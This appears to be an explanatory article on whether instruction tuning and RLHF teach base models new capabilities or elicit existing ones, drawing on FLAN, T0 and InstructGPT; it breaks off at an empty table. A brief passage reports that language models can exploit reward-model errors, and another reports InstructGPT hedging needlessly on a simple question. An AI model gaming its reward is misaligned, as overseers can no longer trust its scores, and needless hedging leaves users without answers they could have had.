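# Instruction tuning and human feedback: new capability or better elicitation from the same base model?

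## What fine-tuning adds to a base model, and what counts as a new capability

Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) further train a language model that has already learned to predict a large body of text. Instruction tuning uses many tasks phrased as instructions, paired with the answers the developer wants. RLHF uses people's preferences between answers. Much of the way assistants such as ChatGPT respond comes from this kind of training. In the early cases, it took little computation compared with the earlier training and left the model the same size, yet the tuned model often looked far more capable. Researchers still disagree about why. Some think the base model already had the ability and tuning brought it out, while others think tuning can teach a model to do things it couldn't do before. They disagree partly about the evidence and in good part about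 what should count as something the base model could already do.

### Base models, prompts and scale

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. During pretraining, the developer has the network predict each next token in books, web pages, code and forum threads, and adjusts its numerical weights to reduce the error. The result is a base model. Post-training is all training after that point. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which includes instruction tuning, is the part of post-training that uses example prompts with the desired answers.

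Learning to predict text teaches a model more than style. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, explains why. A model needs some version of the procedure for long multiplication to correctly continue a page that asks for 347 × 28 and begins a worked solution, and it needs the rules of chess to continue the record of a game.

Pretraining does not tie such skills to a user's request, though. On the web, a question may be followed by an answer or by more questions, and a base model continues with whichever is more likely. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, might go on to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned with human feedback,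 replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back. Tuning can also make models respond to a text when they are meant to continue it. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) describes a collection of machine-written English and Czech texts for which models were meant to continue a given passage. Unless the prompt told them to do so, the tuned models tended to analyse the passage, summarise it or answer questions about it.

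A user can get answers from a base model without any training by writing the input so that an answer is the natural continuation. One way is to write it as a dialogue between a person and a helpful assistant; Marks and colleagues mention a 2021 prompt that opened with fourteen such conversations. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, defined the usual terms. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt adds more, typically 10 to 100. The weights stay fixed in all three cases. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions that GPT-3 had to answer without looking anything up, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The examples presumably did not contain the answers to the new questions, so most of the gain probably came from showing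 the model what kind of reply was wanted. Brown and colleagues left open whether examples teach a model a task or help it recognise one from pretraining, and the dispute about fine-tuning is over much the same question.

People may call a model "bigger" because it has more parameters (the weights that training adjusts), more training text (counted in tokens), or more training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that training takes). For a standard model, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, the approximation that *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026), an overview for engineers, gives its pretraining compute as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10²³ operations. The formula therefore implies about 300 billion training tokens.

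These quantities can vary independently. Türkoğlu recounts that Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters of an earlier model, Gopher, and was trained on more text with the same compute. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, against Gopher's 60.0%. One estimate in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the study behind Chinchilla, is that a model with GPT-3's parameter count should be trained on 4.3 trillion tokens, about fourteen times as many as GPT-3 was trained on.

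GPT-3's pretraining took 3,640 units of compute, while InstructGPT's supervised stage took 4.9 and its reinforcement learning took 60. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) argued that because the procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, it had little room to teach new capabilities. It could instead be thought of as "unlocking" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to elicit with prompts alone. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since a small amount of the right data might still teach something. The ratio is also dated, since the scale of post-training grew substantially during 2025, according to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter companion to the essay by Marks and colleagues.

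### What a higher score can mean

Suppose a base model scores 30% on a test and its tuned version scores 60%. The gain could have one or more of four causes. The tuned model may have a new skill, or it may be using an old skill more reliably. It may have learned to put its answers in a form that the scoring program can read. If a person or another model grades the answers, they may only look better.

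A good early candidate for a new skill is Codex, a family of GPT models that OpenAI trained further on Python code. For *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote 164 programming problems with unit tests, short checks that run the code to see whether it works. Plain GPT models solved almost none on the first attempt, and the mid-sized ones that the team sampled repeatedly were still near zero after 100 attempts per problem. The 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% on the first attempt, and Codex solved 70.2% with 100 attempts per problem. Starting from a pretrained GPT model made training faster but gave no better final result than starting without one, so the skill must have come very largely from the code. However, the extra training ran to 100 billion tokens, perhaps a third of GPT-3's whole pretraining. That volume is closer to a second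 pretraining, so Codex is weak evidence about what a short round of instruction tuning can do. The skill was also not entirely new, since the team began the project after noticing that GPT-3 could write simple programs.

Greater reliability can produce gains just as striking. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ProRL, a small model given prolonged reinforcement learning, with the model it started from, which had already had some post-training. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, the starting model was right in 12% of single attempts and ProRL in 96%. With 2,048 attempts at each puzzle, both models solved every one, so ProRL was far more reliable but solved no puzzle that the starting model couldn't.

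Fine-tuning can also raise a model's score by fixing the format of its answers. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, studied ten versions of a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, that different groups had trained further with reinforcement learning. On many problems, part of the gain arose because the base model had often failed to put a final answer in the box that the grading program checks. Of 395 problems that the base model rarely solved, Duan set aside 146 for the main analysis because more than a quarter of the base model's attempts had no final answer. The share of such attempts had a correlation of only 0.26 with the later gain, so format explains only some of the improvement.

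*The Grounding Gap* (2026), which compares how people and models describe abstract concepts, found that adding examples to the prompt reversed the ranking of base and tuned models. The task was to list four properties of a concept, and with the original one-example prompt, more than half of the base models' outputs did not parse as four properties. When both base and tuned models were given three examples, the base models matched human answers better. The choice of examples can also bias the answers. When the extra examples were chosen to favour one category of property, the base models' answers shifted towards it by 6 to 8 percentage points, about twice the shift in the tuned models.

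On answers that only look better, Türkoğlu describes a study in which training on selected conversations raised a model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4, but barely changed its MMLU score. The higher MT-Bench score still has value, because clear answers are more useful than muddled ones and MMLU does not measure clarity. But a preference score cannot by itself show that a model has learned more facts or reasons better.

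### Accessible support

Evaluators can check for better formatting and presentation, at least in principle, by regrading the answers. Telling a new skill from an old one that has become more reliable is harder, because it requires a definition of what the earlier model could do. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines this as the model's accessible support, the set of behaviours it can practically produce under finite budgets of sampling, search and further optimisation. Post-training counts as elicitation when it makes behaviours in this set more reliable, and as capability creation when it adds new capabilities by bringing in behaviours from outside the set.

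On this definition, the training method alone does not determine whether a capability is new. Li and Liu think the common view of supervised fine-tuning as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery is too coarse. Supervised training on solutions from a stronger model or a long search may teach a model to produce solutions it would never have reached alone. Reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its starting point may only increase how often it gives answers it could already produce.

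The words "practically" and "finite" are the most important in the definition. A language model turns its internal scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities with a function called softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Because no power of *e* is zero, every token gets some probability, and so does every finite text, as Wu and colleagues point out. A base model therefore gives some probability to a correct proof of a hard theorem, along with every incorrect one. If "could already do it" meant "gave it a probability above zero", no training could ever add a capability. But nobody would say a model is able to solve a problem if it succeeds once in a trillion attempts, since at a thousand attempts a second the first success would take about thirty years on average.

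The criterion therefore needs a threshold, usually stated as a number of attempts. The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that is right in 2% of its attempts at a problem therefore has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@100 of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If training raises its pass@1 on that problem to 60%, the model is thirty times as likely to be right on the first attempt, but it may be producing only answers that it would usually have found within 100 attempts before training.

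| Success rate on one attempt | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 84% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | nearly 100% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Chen and colleagues measured the rates of 17% and 0.5% for Codex on two of their problems. In practice nobody knows *p* exactly, and putting an observed success rate into the formula gives a biased estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw *n* answers, more than *k*, and count the *c* correct ones. They then calculate the chance that *k* answers picked at random from the *n* include at least one correct answer. This chance is 1 − C(*n*−*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Finally, they average it over problems.

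Li and Liu also show algebraically that reweighting alone can greatly improve accuracy. Much reinforcement learning on language models maximises a reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the starting model. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by *e*^(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.2, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of *e*⁵, or about 148. A model that was right in 2% of attempts is then right in about 75%, but one that was right once in a billion attempts is right only about once in seven million, so its score on any ordinary test stays at zero. Real training only approximates this ideal, but the example shows how much the result can depend on the starting model.

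Li and Liu think that reward alone is seldom enough to produce behaviours like that one-in-a-billion answer. They describe a barrier of unlikely intermediate steps that ordinary sampling does not get through, as in long reasoning or work with several tools. Getting past it takes something more, such as a search that keeps promising partial solutions, rewards for good intermediate steps, or information from outside the model.

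Elicitation is still useful when pass@k is high, because the measure assumes that someone can pick out the correct attempt. In one comparison by Chen and colleagues, a further-tuned Codex solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt and 77.5% when using unit tests to pick the best of 100. Using the model's own probabilities to pick instead gave 44.5%, so a user with no tests to run gains rather little from the other 99 attempts.

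The measure can also mislead about what a model can do. Wu and colleagues calculate that a model that fails 8,192 times in a row may still, at the usual 95% confidence, have a success rate of up to 0.037%, or about one in 2,700. A model can also succeed by luck. Blind guessing on a four-option question gets the right answer at least once in 16 attempts about 99% of the time, so *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) recommends reading a sample of the successful answers to check whether the reasoning is sound. A base model sampled with a poor prompt, or at the wrong "temperature" (the setting that controls randomness), will appear to lack abilities it has. For one mid-sized Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that a low temperature was best for a single attempt and a much higher one was best for 100 attempts.

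Nothing about the model determines the right number of attempts to allow. If a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, a researcher who allows 100 attempts would count the problem as out of reach, but one who allows 100,000 would not. The two can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree on whether training created a capability. Li and Liu concede that accessible support has no unique estimator and present it as a diagnostic idea, which seems right. It at least requires anyone who claims a new capability to state the prompt and number of attempts with which the old model failed.

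Qu adds a complication about solutions just outside the budget. A model may reliably carry out every step when given them one at a time, yet never combine them. In Qu's experiments on small models, reinforcement learning could fail to improve such models when no complete solution turned up during training. A modest amount of supervised practice at combining the steps was enough for reinforcement learning to work. By the test of accessible support, the finished skill is new, although the model could already do each step.

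## FLAN, T0 and Flan-PaLM: the first gains from instruction tuning

In autumn 2021, two research groups independently found that a short round of training on many tasks could make a language model better at tasks outside that training. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, by Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) at Google, introduced FLAN. A few weeks later, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, by Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), introduced T0, a model from the open research collaboration BigScience. Both groups wanted a model that could work from an instruction alone, whereas GPT-3 often did much worse without worked examples in its prompt.

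### From datasets to instructions

Both groups started with existing datasets built for other purposes, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative. The FLAN team sorted 62 of them into 12 clusters by task type and wrote ten templates for each dataset to turn its entries into instructions. In natural language inference, for example, an entry consists of a premise, a hypothesis and a label for whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. A template can turn this into a question about whether the hypothesis is true if the premise is, with "yes", "maybe" or "no" as the answer. In up to three of the ten templates, the team reversed the task, for instance by having the model write a film review.

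Training then makes the desired answers more probable. For an instruction *x* and an answer made of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the supervised loss is

L = −Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁).

If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss. If the probability is 0.01, it adds about 4.6. Pretraining applies this formula to every token of a text, while instruction tuning usually applies it only to the tokens of the answer, as *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) explains. The formula doesn't require the model to use the instruction, because any pattern that makes the right answer more likely lowers the loss, including a good guess at the kind of answer the dataset contains.

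Wei and colleagues tested FLAN on each cluster of similar tasks by tuning a separate model without that cluster or any other that was too similar. The model tested on natural language inference, for example, was tuned without any inference or paraphrase datasets. For T0, Sanh and colleagues trained one main model and withheld four types of task from it, including natural language inference and working out what a pronoun refers to.

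### Gains over GPT-3 and over the base model

FLAN has 137 billion parameters, slightly fewer than GPT-3. Its instruction tuning took less than 2% as many steps as its pretraining and covered only about 250 million tokens (30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens). With no examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and on 10 it beat GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had examples. T0 has only 11 billion parameters, a sixteenth as many as GPT-3, and it matched or beat GPT-3 without examples on 9 of 11 datasets. Parameter count exaggerates GPT-3's advantage over T0, though, because T0's base model had trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as GPT-3.

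Hyung Won Chung and colleagues at Google extended instruction tuning in 2022 to more than 1,800 tasks and to PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. The training data included prompts with and without examples, and some answers spelled out the reasoning. Wei and Tay (2022) report in *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute* that the tuning took 0.2% as much compute as PaLM's pretraining. The tuned model, Flan-PaLM, scored 9.4 points higher than PaLM on average, according to *Large Language Models: A Survey* (2024).

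The same data produced Flan-T5, a family of much smaller models. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) report that a 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored 52.4% on MMLU with examples in the prompt, compared with 47.1% for the 175-billion-parameter OPT-IML-Max. OPT-IML-Max was also instruction-tuned, so this comparison is better evidence about the choice of base model and tuning data than about what tuning adds.

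A better test of what tuning adds is to compare FLAN with its own base model and give the base model examples in its prompt. The numbers below come from the appendix to the FLAN paper. The translation row averages BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation, across six language directions. The other rows show the percentage of correct answers.

| Task, absent from tuning | Base model, no examples | Base model, with examples | FLAN, no examples |
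|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 10.0 | 31.7 | 31.0 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 |
| ANLI R1 (hard inference) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |

On the first three tasks, five or ten examples helped as much as tuning did. The base model could evidently already translate, and tuning removed the need to show it that a translation was wanted. On StoryCloze and ANLI, tuning did clearly better than examples. Tuning may have taught the model something, or the examples may have been a poor way to bring out what it already knew. Wei and colleagues used prompts written for GPT-3 and did not adapt them. Pass@k would not help much in deciding between these explanations, because a model that guesses repeatedly can get the right answer by luck.

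The FLAN paper also gives the base model a better chance by using prompt tuning, in which the weights stay fixed while an algorithm searches for a short string of numerical vectors, ten in this case, to put in front of the input. The experiment covered eight language-understanding datasets and used versions of FLAN that had not been trained on similar tasks. With 32 training examples per dataset, the base model averaged 64 and FLAN averaged 78. With the full training sets, they averaged 79 and 87. The optimised prompt closed only part of the gap, and on one dataset about word meanings the base model was still near chance, at 54.9% against FLAN's 74.0%. This is the best evidence in the early papers that instruction tuning did more than supply a missing cue, but it is not decisive, because ten vectors may be too few to bring out everything a model can do.

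Instruction tuning helped least on tasks that already resembled pretraining. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven datasets where the task was to finish a sentence or a paragraph. Sanh and colleagues raised T0's median score on one such dataset, HellaSwag, from 34% to 58% by removing the instruction from the prompt. One would expect this pattern if much of the usual gain comes from telling the model what the task is.

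### More tasks and larger models

Scores on unseen tasks rose as Wei and colleagues went from one cluster of training tasks to seven, although the sentiment cluster added little. Longpre and colleagues found that, for all but the smallest Flan-T5, scores on unseen tasks kept rising up to the full set of 1,836 training tasks, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tasks. Scores on tasks in the training set peaked at around 200 training tasks. Removing reversed tasks lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's MMLU score with no examples from 50.3% to 41.7%. So models learn something from varied training tasks that carries over to other tasks, though these results don't show what it is.

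Instruction tuning improved Google's models of 68 and 137 billion parameters on unseen tasks but made those of 8 billion and below worse. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks might use up a small model's capacity. However, Sanh and colleagues got gains with a model of 3 billion parameters. They thought this might be because their base model had first learned by filling in gaps in text and because their prompts, written by 36 contributors, were more varied. The harm to small models was therefore probably specific to Google's set-up.

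### Do the models follow the instructions?

Wei and colleagues interpreted their results as evidence that FLAN had learned to follow instructions, and they tested this by removing the instructions from training. One model was trained only on inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence and its French translation. It averaged 37.3 over four unseen task clusters, against 55.2 for FLAN. Part of that gap may be because the test included instructions and the model's training had not. But a second model, trained and tested with the dataset's name in place of an instruction, still averaged only 47.0. Training with instructions clearly helped, though more on some tasks than others. The model trained only on inputs and outputs scored 15.0 on translation, about half of FLAN's 30.7, but 50.5 on inference, much closer to FLAN's 56.2.

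Webson and Pavlick (2021) looked at inference much more closely in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, using more than 30 templates, some sensible, some irrelevant and some misleading. T0++, a version of T0 trained on more datasets, scored 78% both when the prompt asked whether one sentence justified the other and when it asked whether the text was grammatically correct. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that obeyed the second prompt would have always answered yes and scored 52.7%. T0++ still scored 72% when a remark about Middle English inflections replaced the question.

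Prompt wording still had an effect. When each category of prompt was taken as a whole, T0++ did significantly better with sensible prompts than with misleading or irrelevant ones, and it was the only model in the study to do so without examples. T0++ may have learned what people usually ask about a pair of sentences, and relied on that more than on the actual wording.

Kung and Peng (2023) made a stronger claim in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* They tuned a 770-million-parameter model on hundreds of tasks, and in one version they cut each task's definition down to a list of permitted labels, or to nothing if the answer was free text. This model did almost as well as one tuned with the full definitions. Random guessing among the permitted labels scored 42.6% on classification. The tuned model scored 43% after seeing one example per training task, and the untuned model scored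 about 13%. Tuning raised the share of answers in a valid format from 27% to 97%, so nearly all of this gain could come from learning the format. With 200 examples per task, the tuned model reached 52%, which guessing does not explain.

Two features of the experiment weaken the claim. First, the prompts used to compare definitions also contained two worked examples, so a model could often infer the task without a definition. Second, classification tasks need little instruction beyond the list of labels. Consistent with this, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) found in *Did You Read the Instructions?* that they could delete 60% of the words in task definitions without hurting performance, and that performance fell much only when they removed the description of the output, especially the labels. Tasks with free-text answers depend more on the instruction. When Kung and Peng gave stripped-down definitions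 to Alpaca, a later model tuned on more varied instructions, its score on free-text tasks fell from 44 to 35.

I think these studies suggest that the early models learned to recognise tasks and answer formats, and used the details of an instruction only weakly.

The original tests could not have exposed this weakness. As *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) points out, they mainly measured success on new tasks, not whether a model would depart from a familiar task when told to. The tests were also unlike what people ask of assistants. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that raters much preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 tuned on FLAN's or T0's data.

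### Why the effect carries over to new tasks

Later experiments suggest that much of the link between instructions and answers is already present after pretraining. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models on answers alone, and the models then followed instructions. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) reports the same effect. Hewitt and colleagues also tuned models on one narrow kind of request, such as poetry, and the models then wrote recipes when asked. They even got a pretrained model to follow instructions by adjusting its next-token probabilities with a few simple handwritten rules. A few rules cannot contain the knowledge needed to answer varied requests, so that knowledge must have come from pretraining.

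A difference in training may explain why these results seem to conflict with FLAN's poor scores after training without instructions. FLAN's model was trained on inputs and outputs with no instructions, which may have taught it to expect inputs alone. Hewitt and colleagues left out the inputs too and trained the model only on answers.

In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) instruction-tuned 90 models using a recipe based on FLAN's. They found that a tuned model's performance on a task correlated significantly with its base model's performance when the prompt contained examples. They conclude that pretraining data limits what both models can solve. The correlation fits that view but does not establish it, because the correlation would remain even if tuning added the same amount of skill on every task. The tasks that were harder for the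 base model would still be harder for the tuned one.

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*. They tuned newer base models on about 123,000 examples, and in one version they damaged every instruction, for example by shuffling, deleting or misspelling a quarter of its words. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 scored 74.3% on MMLU whether it was tuned on clean instructions, tuned on damaged ones or not tuned at all. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the scores were 80.6%, 80.0% and 79.9% respectively. A reader could usually still understand the damaged instructions, so the experiment does not show that instructions are irrelevant. The comparison with the untuned model is more informative, because with five examples in the MMLU prompt, the base model did as well on that test without this kind of tuning as with it.

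### Instruction data in pretraining

One possible reason recent base models gain so little is that developers now often put instruction data into pretraining. The idea is almost as old as FLAN. ExT5, which Longpre and colleagues include in their history, mixed such tasks with pretraining in November 2021. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes the practice as a warm-up late in training and cites evidence that about 1% of instruction data at this point significantly reduces the amount of instruction tuning needed afterwards.

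*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) measures how adding instruction data to pretraining affects test scores. The developers continued pretraining the same partly trained model in two ways, once on natural text alone and once with 7% instruction data added. The instruction data raised the MMLU score by roughly 7 points, with comparable gains in mathematics and code, enough to change the order of models on public leaderboards. Someone who compared the two models without knowing their training data might attribute the higher scores to a better architecture or more knowledge.

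Pretraining can include far more instruction-style data than early instruction tuning used. According to *UltraBERT* (2026), FLAN data and StackExchange questions and answers make up 2.5% of the two trillion tokens used to pretrain UltraBERT, a model that fills in missing words. That is about 50 billion tokens, roughly 200 times as many as were used to tune FLAN. UltraBERT's base model can answer multiple-choice questions without examples or further tuning.

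"Base model" therefore no longer reliably means a model trained only on ordinary text. Even in 2021 the distinction was not sharp, because the web contains pages of trivia questions with their answers, as Sanh and colleagues noted. But when developers deliberately mix instruction data into pretraining, a base model's matching its tuned version on a test shows only that the later tuning added little there. The ability may still have come from the instruction data.

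## InstructGPT: a small model preferred to one a hundred times larger

FLAN and T0 learned mostly from questions with fixed answers. A request for a story or a list of ideas has no such answer, but people can usually say which of two attempts they like better. OpenAI used these judgements to train InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 at three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters), and raters preferred the smallest tuned model's answers to those of the largest untuned one. OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default on its paid service in January 2022, ten months before it launched ChatGPT.

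### Three stages of training

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly by a screening test, to write and rank answers. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out an earlier InstructGPT model, and the contractors wrote the rest.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts, for which the contractors wrote the answers they would want to see. The model began to overfit after one pass through this data, getting worse at predicting the exact words of demonstrations it had not seen. Raters still liked its answers better after more passes, so the team trained it for 16.

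In the second stage, the team trained a reward model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. The reward model, which has 6 billion parameters, reads a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and produces a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). For a pair in which the contractor preferred *y*₁ to *y*₂, the loss is

L = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)).

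Training averages this loss over all the pairs for a prompt and then over prompts. The formula treats the gap between two rewards as the log-odds that a person will prefer the first answer. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 2 means 88%. The loss is about 0.3 when the reward model scores the preferred answer one point higher than the other, and about 1.3 when it scores it one point lower.

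People disagree about answers, which limits how accurate a reward model can be. To test how well reward models generalise, Ouyang and colleagues trained them on some contractors' rankings and left out others'. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors they had trained on and 69.6% of those made by the others. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

The third stage, reinforcement learning, used about 31,000 customer prompts and no new human answers or ratings. The language model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model wrote 256,000 answers in all, or about eight per prompt. Training aimed to maximise the average of

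*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)).

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and π₀(*y*|*x*) is the probability given by the supervised model that this stage started from. The average of the logarithm over the model's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. β sets how much reward the model must gain to offset a given divergence, and OpenAI used 0.02.

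The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it trained on, and a model that drifts too far may find bad answers with high scores. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, also point out that without a penalty, even with a perfect reward, the best strategy is to give the single highest-scoring answer every time, so the model loses all its variety. In OpenAI's tests, raters gave poor scores to models trained with β at 0 or 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

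### The ideal solution

The exact solution to this objective is the reweighting of old probabilities described earlier. To see why, write the reweighted distribution for a single prompt as π*, with *Z* as the total that makes the probabilities sum to one:

π*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) *e*^(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*, where *Z* = Σ π₀(*y*) *e*^(*r*(*y*)/β).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of π*:

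*r*(*y*) = β log(π*(*y*) / π₀(*y*)) + β log *Z*.

Substituting this into the objective makes the π₀ terms cancel, which leaves

β log *Z* − β Σ π(*y*) log(π(*y*) / π*(*y*)).

The first term does not depend on π. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof line by line.

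In the earlier example, the probability of a good answer rose from 2% to about 75% because its reward was 5β higher than that of the alternatives. An answer that starts with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its reward, because the formula only multiplies the starting probability.

Li and Liu derive a related rule that a rare answer overtakes a common one when its reward advantage exceeds β times the logarithm of the ratio of their old probabilities. An answer a thousand times rarer needs an advantage of 6.9β, and one a million times rarer needs 13.8β. A small change in reward near this threshold can therefore produce a large change in behaviour.

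With OpenAI's β of 0.02, an advantage of 5β is a reward gap of only 0.1, so people would choose the better answer about 52.5% of the time. If they would choose it 73% of the time, the gap is 1 and the multiplier in the formula is *e*⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. The ideal solution could therefore make an answer common even if the starting model would practically never have produced it. So although the objective reweights old probabilities, this does not by itself show that human feedback only elicits existing abilities.

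### Where real training departs from the ideal

Real training probably comes nowhere near this extreme, mainly because PPO can only reinforce answers that the model writes. With about eight answers per prompt, an answer with a one-in-a-billion chance would almost certainly never appear, so training would not directly reinforce it. This limit is a better argument for elicitation than the formula.

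The formula also treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on one kind of request can change its answers to another. About 96% of OpenAI's data was in English, yet when Ouyang and colleagues asked in French for a story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote one in French. GPT-3 replied with three more story assignments. InstructGPT answered a similar request in Swedish mostly in English. Ouyang and colleagues report that GPT-3 could also do tasks in other languages and answer questions about code, but needed more careful prompting. They chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour and did not measure how often it occurred.

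Another departure comes from errors in the reward model, which Korbak and colleagues note language models can learn to exploit. A reward model can also accurately learn an unhelpful preference. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed several factors. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedges like this partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims.

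Finally, the old probabilities in the formula come from the supervised model, not from GPT-3. Even if reinforcement learning only reweighted those probabilities, the model could have learned something earlier from the contractors' 13,000 demonstrations.

### What the raters preferred

Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. They still preferred InstructGPT in 71% of comparisons when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt designed to make it follow instructions.

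The prompt removed roughly half of InstructGPT's advantage on the log-odds scale that the reward model uses, where 85% is about 1.7 and 71% is about 0.9. Two of the researchers spent only an hour each looking for good prompts, and the team used the one that scored highest with the reward model. A more thorough attempt at elicitation might have closed more of the gap.

The comparison could also have favoured InstructGPT because the raters had helped to train it and the prompts came from people using an earlier version. The team therefore repeated the comparison with contractors who had produced no training data, and with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The results were similar in both cases.

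Raters also checked answers for specific faults. In tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, such as summarising a document, InstructGPT models made something up in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They also followed explicit constraints more often, such as a maximum number of paragraphs, and ignored the task less often. These improvements are useful in practice, and sticking to the source improves more than an answer's style.

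InstructGPT was easier to steer than GPT-3, towards toxic text as well as respectful text. When the prompt asked for respectful text, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for biased and offensive text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3.

The choice of training tasks mattered a great deal. Ouyang and colleagues also tuned the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples each from the FLAN and T0 datasets. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version in 78% of comparisons and to the T0 version in 79%. Even the supervised model, trained on 13,000 demonstrations, did better than both. Classification and question answering, prominent in the FLAN and T0 data, made up only about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. So these win rates mostly show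 the value of training on the kinds of request that appear in the test, and are weaker evidence about human feedback as a method.

### The alignment tax

Training on human feedback initially made the models worse at several standard tests. OpenAI called this loss an "alignment tax" and worried that developers would avoid safety training if it made their models worse at other tasks. The table shows scores when the prompt includes examples. Scores for HellaSwag and RTE are the percentage of correct answers. SQuADv2 and DROP, which test reading comprehension, are scored by overlap with the correct answer, and translation is scored with BLEU.

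| Test | GPT-3, 1.3B | InstructGPT, 1.3B | GPT-3, 175B | 175B after feedback, no pretraining text | InstructGPT, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
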